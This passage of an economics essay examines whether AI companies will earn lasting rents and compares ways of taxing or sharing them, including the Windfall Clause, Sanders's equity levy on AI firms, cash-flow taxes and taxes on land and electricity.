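0.2 × $300 + 0.8 × $50 = $100.

The state expects to collect $40 and pay out $40, so on average it raises nothing from this investment, which is the right result because the investment contained no rent. If another investor has better access and a 30 per cent chance of success, the same stake is worth $150 before tax and $125 after the tax and the refund. The state collects $25 on average, half of the $50 by which the stake's value exceeded its cost. A tax that treats gains and losses alike therefore falls on the rent and not on the reward for bearing risk.

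Large investors can often get much of this refund already, where the law lets them deduct losses from other gains. A fund with five of these stakes, one of which succeeds, has gains of $400 and losses of $400 and owes nothing. A founder usually has only one company, and if it fails, much of the loss is years of pay the founder never received, which no tax office refunds. The reply from risk is therefore stronger for founders than for the funds that back them, at least up to a point.

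How large a gain must be before part of it counts as unearned is a matter of judgment. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that a few entrepreneurs in new technology now earn huge sums while most earn little. They doubt that Bill Gates would have worked or invested much less had he known that the state would take half of his returns above $10 billion. They offer no measurement, but it seems unlikely that many founders plan around earnings above that level. Investors may be more sensitive, because a fund's rare enormous successes have to pay for all its failures.

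Where anyone with the right skills can enter a field, Korinek and Stiglitz expect entry to continue until the average innovator only breaks even. Some winners will still be extremely rich. A large fortune is not enough to show that an industry earns rents, because it leaves out the money other people lost.

### Whether AI rents last

If competition removes the laboratories' profits, there will be little innovator rent to dispute. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) models an economy in which robots and AI take over most tasks, and asks where a surplus could last. Robots earn only an ordinary return because manufacturers can always build more of them, and competition reduces the return on computers too. The lasting surplus comes from intellectual property. Customers pay the owner of a trained model more than the model costs to run because rivals cannot easily reproduce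 it or its reputation.

Wossnig assumes that this surplus equals a quarter of the value that AI and office workers produce together, or roughly an eighth of the economy's output. He bases the figure on studies of other industries with high markups. Without this assumption, competition in his model leaves no permanent surplus. The simulation therefore shows who would hold a permanent surplus, but is not evidence that one will exist.

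Wossnig also varies the amount of competition. The rent shrinks as more companies offer similar models and as open models that anyone can download catch up, and it disappears at full competition. His main case is a country such as Britain that buys its AI from abroad. Foreign owners end up with about 69 per cent of that country's capital when the leading companies face no competition, and their share falls towards zero as competition increases. If AI companies instead gained pricing power and took over whole jobs, the rent could double to a quarter of output or even approach half. Wossnig sets the level of competition by hand, so the model cannot predict which of these outcomes will happen.

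Prices so far suggest that no company keeps an advantage for long with the same model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September summary of Epoch AI's research (Roodman and Bye, 2026), estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could answer 75 per cent of a test's PhD-level science questions correctly for about $0.30 a question. Less than eighteen months later a newer OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004. The cost falls by 66 per cent a quarter at first and by 32 per cent a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology remove that premium.

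Prices can fall without profits falling, because a company whose costs drop just as fast keeps its margin. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, interprets the same research as good news for the leading companies, since their models also become cheaper to run and so compete better with open ones. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home computer trailed the leaders by a year or less, which would make it hard to hold a market with any fixed level of ability. Both could be right if the leaders keep earning a premium by releasing better models. But then much of the premium is quasi-rent, because they must keep paying for research to stay ahead, an expense that a landlord in central London does not have.

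Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but that it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Lower prices and discounts had cost it about $600 million between the two quarters. The loss makes the business look weaker than it is, because it includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without them, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8 per cent of revenue, which is respectable but far below the 25 per cent of value added that Wossnig assumes.

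Anthropic's owners may still have gained a great deal. The company's net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because its convertible notes, loans that lenders can exchange for shares, had risen in value. Investors were paying for profits they expected later, and one quarter's accounts cannot show whether they are right. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. These commitments could widen its margins if long-term capacity proves as cheap as it hopes, or produce enormous losses if prices fall faster than sales grow.

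Even if the laboratories' profits were low, others could still gain. Customers benefit from lower prices, and some of the money goes to the owners of scarce resources. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on computing capacity rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. Competing suppliers can eliminate that premium by building more data centres, except for any part that goes to the owners of well-placed land.

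## Proposals to tax or share AI windfalls

Mill wanted Parliament to act before land values rose, but investors have already paid enormous sums for the profits they expect from AI. Current proposals differ widely in how they treat these investors. Under an early proposal, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profit, which costs shareholders little when the promise is made. A bill in the U.S. Senate would give the public half the shares of the largest AI companies. Economists have also proposed taxing the rent from whatever stays scarce as AI advances.

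### A promise made in advance

O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever reach a size that no company has yet seen. The trigger is profit as a share of world output, so the threshold rises as the world grows richer. Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). Under their illustrative rates, it would owe $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit:

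| Part of the profit | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion (up to 0.1% of world output) | 0% | $0 |
| Next $2,412 billion (0.1% to 1%) | 1% | $24 billion |
| Last $2,320 billion (1% to 10%) | 20% | $464 billion |

The rate would be 20 per cent on profits above 1 per cent of world output and 50 per cent on profits above 10 per cent. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would have to make more than $1.2 trillion in annual profit to reach the 20 per cent rate. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion.

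The money would go to a body that spends it to benefit people everywhere. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would run this body and how it would divide the money among countries, though they suggest outside review and perhaps elected decision-makers.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that even a company with a real chance of such profits has reason to sign, because the promise costs little if the company makes it early enough. For example, a company in 2019 might have had a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, those payments were worth $65 billion in 2019, and 1 per cent of that is about $650 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015 gave away roughly two-thirds as much that year. In return for signing, the company might recruit researchers more easily and face less pressure for heavier taxes.

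But the cost rises quickly as success becomes more likely. At a 20 per cent chance of success, the same promise costs $13 billion, or about $200 billion if payments would also start after 15 years instead of 41. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive. No company had signed when they wrote, and none seems to have signed since. OpenAI had a related arrangement that capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

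Like Mill's tax, the Windfall Clause is meant to be agreed before the gains arrive. A promise made while huge profits are still unlikely takes very little from anyone who has paid for a claim on them. However, the Clause binds only companies that choose to sign it, and investors may prefer those that have not. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could make its donations in shares and sell new investors a separate class of shares with a prior claim on profits. This would protect the new investors but make the donated shares worth less.

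### A public stake in the companies

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the American law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2025) propose an equity levy, a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in their own newly issued shares. The Treasury would decide which companies count as AI firms and might exempt those with low revenue. They leave the rate to politicians but do not want the state to gain control of the companies. The shares could go directly to the public, or to a public fund that would vote them and could borrow against them. The levy would also apply to companies that owe no income tax because they are still making losses.

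Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely partly on the argument that the public contributed the training data. They point to a settlement in which Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, gave the people suing it a 23 per cent stake.

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a much larger levy, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. Each company would issue enough new shares for the Treasury to own half the total. The President would appoint a commission of seven from lists drawn up in Congress, and the commission would manage the shares and choose directors for the companies' boards. Those directors could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit. Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of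 the fund's value on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing.

The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee the day Sanders introduced it, which is the last action listed on FastDemocracy's tracking page, *S 4825* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it.

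Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has 100 shares, each worth $10 billion. As the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, the company would have to satisfy the bill by creating 100 new shares for the Treasury, rather than handing over 50 existing ones. Each of the 200 shares would then be worth $5 billion, so the existing shareholders and the state would hold $500 billion each. Someone who had bought a share for $10 billion the day before would lose $5 billion.

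Mill's price guarantee rules out this loss. The levy also treats the founder, the early investor and last week's buyer alike, whatever they did or risked. George might have had more sympathy for the levy, because the bill's findings call AI "a public resource". He thought nobody could buy a good title to what belonged to the public, though he made that claim only about land.

Shareholders would probably sue, arguing that the government had taken their property without compensation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that new shares dilute the old ones without confiscating them, and that governments may collect taxes in kind. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The distinction between dilution and confiscation may matter in court, but a shareholder loses as much from this dilution as from the seizure of half their shares.

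The bill could do more harm by discouraging new investment than by taking from existing holders. A one-time levy on existing companies alone would not undo anything they had already built. But the bill would also cover every company that passes $200 million in future, so investors in a young company would expect to lose half of it if it succeeded and get no refund if it failed.

Companies already in the scheme would have to give the Treasury one new share for every share they issued to anyone else. Suppose the company in the example raises $10 billion from new investors and builds a data centre worth $10 billion. The company is now worth $1,010 billion, and private holders own half of it, or $505 billion. The new investors need shares worth the $10 billion they paid, which leaves the old private holders with $495 billion, $5 billion less than before. The old holders would break even only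 if the data centre were worth $20 billion. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead of issuing shares, or to build less. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that an equity levy would reduce investment in AI, but consider this a smaller danger than the harm AI is already doing.

The promised payments also look optimistic. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. Five per cent of that is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Sanders told reporters the money would come from dividends. Private holders would receive the same dividend on their half of the shares, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, and many of them make no profit yet. The first payments would probably be much smaller than $1,000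 unless the fund sold shares or borrowed against them.

OpenAI has suggested a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, as Roll Call reported. After Sanders published his bill, President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary way for the public to own shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, object that companies could use such deals to buy lighter regulation, and that a later administration could cancel them.

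### Taxing only the new value

A levy that exempted each company's value on a fixed date would come closer to Mill's rule. Suppose the state values a company at $1 trillion on that date, and three years later it is worth $1.6 trillion. A levy of half the increase would be $300 billion, which the company could pay by issuing the state about 23 new shares for every 100 existing ones. The existing holders' shares would then be worth $1.3 trillion, $300 billion more than on the fixed date.

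But investors had also paid for the growth they expected. If they want 10 per cent a year and the company pays no dividends, $1 trillion has to become $1.33 trillion in three years to give them that return. If the levy exempts that growth too, which is the strict reading of Mill's guarantee, it applies only to the remaining $270 billion, and the state gets $135 billion. The state would also have to exempt any money that new investors had put in, which corresponds to improvements to land. If it took half of the unexpected gains without refunding half of the unexpected losses, it would be taxing the reward for risk.

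Valuation would be easier than it was for Britain's Increment Value Duty, because the stock market prices a listed company every day. An unlisted company is harder to value, though the price in its latest share sale gives some guide. A levy on the increase in value would tax both the gains from the growth of society and those from the work of the company's own engineers, because the market price doesn't show how much came from each.

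Sanders's levy requires no valuation, because it takes half of a company's shares whatever they are worth. But companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days, so that the public received shares only in those operations. Google, for example, uses AI throughout its search and advertising, and separating the AI from these businesses could be as contentious as valuing land separately from the building on it.

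### A state that profits from the companies it regulates

The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in The Center Square's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) that the present owners would keep control of the companies and the government would acquire "a conflict of interest when it comes time to regulate them". The sums are large enough to make that conflict a serious worry. If a new safety rule lowered the companies' value by 10 per cent, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person, and voters might well blame the regulator.

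The bill's safeguards would bar commissioners from owning shares in AI companies or coordinating the conduct of competitors, and would require them to publish their votes. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban on coordination, since the fund's directors would pursue the same goals on every board. Non-voting shares would prevent this kind of coordination, but the fund would still lose money whenever regulation reduced the companies' profits.

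Schneier would prefer that the government tax the companies directly and build a public alternative to commercial AI. A tax creates some of the same conflict, because a government that collects 21 per cent of a company's profits also loses money when a rule reduces them. Also owning half the company makes the conflict much larger. It may still be manageable, since Norway's government owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and also regulates the industry.

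Norway is a weaker precedent for how the public would get its shares. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports an objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. He argues that Norway and Alaska filled their funds with revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares in companies that belong to private investors.

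### Taxes on rents, land and energy

Governments may need new sources of revenue even if they don't want to own AI companies. If workers receive 60 per cent of a country's output, a 30 per cent tax on their pay raises 18 per cent of output. If AI cuts the workers' share to 20 per cent, the same tax raises only 6 per cent. The state would need a 90 per cent rate to raise as much as before, and few people would work for a tenth of their pay. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) prove for a simple economy that the most a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, falls towards zero as capital's share approaches 100 per cent.

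Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes as long as people still do most of the consuming. They would also tax rents heavily wherever officials can identify them. In theory, a cash-flow tax targets rents by letting a company deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, but not the interest on its loans.

The $10 billion chip factory in the earlier example earns $2 billion a year, when investors required only $1.5 billion. Under a 50 per cent cash-flow tax, the company saves $5 billion in tax when it builds the factory and then pays $1 billion a year. Its owners have put in $5 billion and keep $1 billion a year, a 20 per cent return. They would earn the same return without the tax, so they still build. The state has in effect put in the other $5 billion. Of the $1 billion it collects each year, $0.75 billion is the 15 per cent return that investors require, and the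 remaining $0.25 billion is half of the factory's economic rent. Under the Sanders bill, the state would get half the factory without contributing to its cost.

The difficulty is that the state must pay its share when projects fail. Young AI companies would claim enormous refunds in years when they spent more than they earned, and legislators may not want to fund them. Korinek and Lockwood concede that treating gains and losses equally is hard.

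They regard windfall clauses and sovereign wealth funds as useful preparation, because both would share the gains if AI proves extremely profitable, without taxing the ordinary return that investors need. Whether this holds for a fund depends on how the state finances it. A fund that buys AI shares at the market price takes nothing from existing holders. Like the state land purchases Mill proposed, it makes money for the public only if the shares earn more than the state pays to borrow.

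Korinek and Lockwood are more critical of taxes on AI's inputs. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. They accept a tax on tokens that people buy for their own use, because it works like any other consumption tax, but they would exempt businesses. They would also avoid taxing compute, the chips and data centres that run AI, because this would discourage investment. For a more distant economy in which autonomous AI systems use much of their own output, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly, because a tax on human consumption would miss that output. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 per cent a year.

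In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey a wider range of policies, including taxes on land and energy. They expect that once AI can do all essential work, chips and robots will become the bottleneck on growth and their owners will receive nearly all income. In that case, only policies that spread the ownership of capital, or tax its income and share out the proceeds, would reduce inequality for long.

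That conclusion depends on which resources people can keep producing. The framework that Growiec and colleagues use does not treat land separately, so it cannot show that land will stay unimportant. When Korinek and Stiglitz included in their model economy a resource that nobody can reproduce, the resource's owners received the rents. A land tax would capture much of the gain from AI in that economy and very little in the one Growiec and colleagues describe.

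Unlike land, electricity is not fixed in supply, because people can build more power stations. The nearest equivalent to land is a site that already has a large grid connection, and a government could tax or auction those connections without reducing the number that exist. A tax on the electricity itself would in the long run act much like a tax on capital, since chips cannot run without power. A low rate would do little damage but also raise little money. A one-gigawatt data centre at full load uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, so a tax of $10 per megawatt-hour would cost it about $88 million, or 0.23 per cent of the $38 billion it takes to build. Matching Korinek and Lockwood's 4 per cent tax on AI capital would take a rate of about $174 per megawatt-hour, well above normal wholesale prices.

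### Moving abroad, and countries without AI companies

Unlike land, companies and their founders can leave a country that taxes them. Critics of the Sanders bill told The Center Square that it would drive AI companies offshore. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company that moved would still owe the levy if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. This might deter existing companies from leaving, but it could not stop founders from starting new ones abroad.

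Most countries have no leading AI companies to tax. Growiec and colleagues observe that inequality within such a country is the same whether the gains go to foreign owners or to autonomous AI systems. An American equity levy would not help these countries, because only Americans would receive the payments. Sanders bases his claim on "the collective knowledge of humanity", yet a Kenyan journalist whose articles helped to train a model would get nothing. The Windfall Clause is fairer in this respect because its benefits are meant for everyone.

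A country that hosts data centres can tax the land around them regardless of who owns the companies. Any country can also tax AI services sold to its residents, and Korinek and Lockwood note that governments could do this through existing sales and value-added taxes. But if competition has pushed prices close to cost, customers will pay most of the tax and the foreign owners will lose little.
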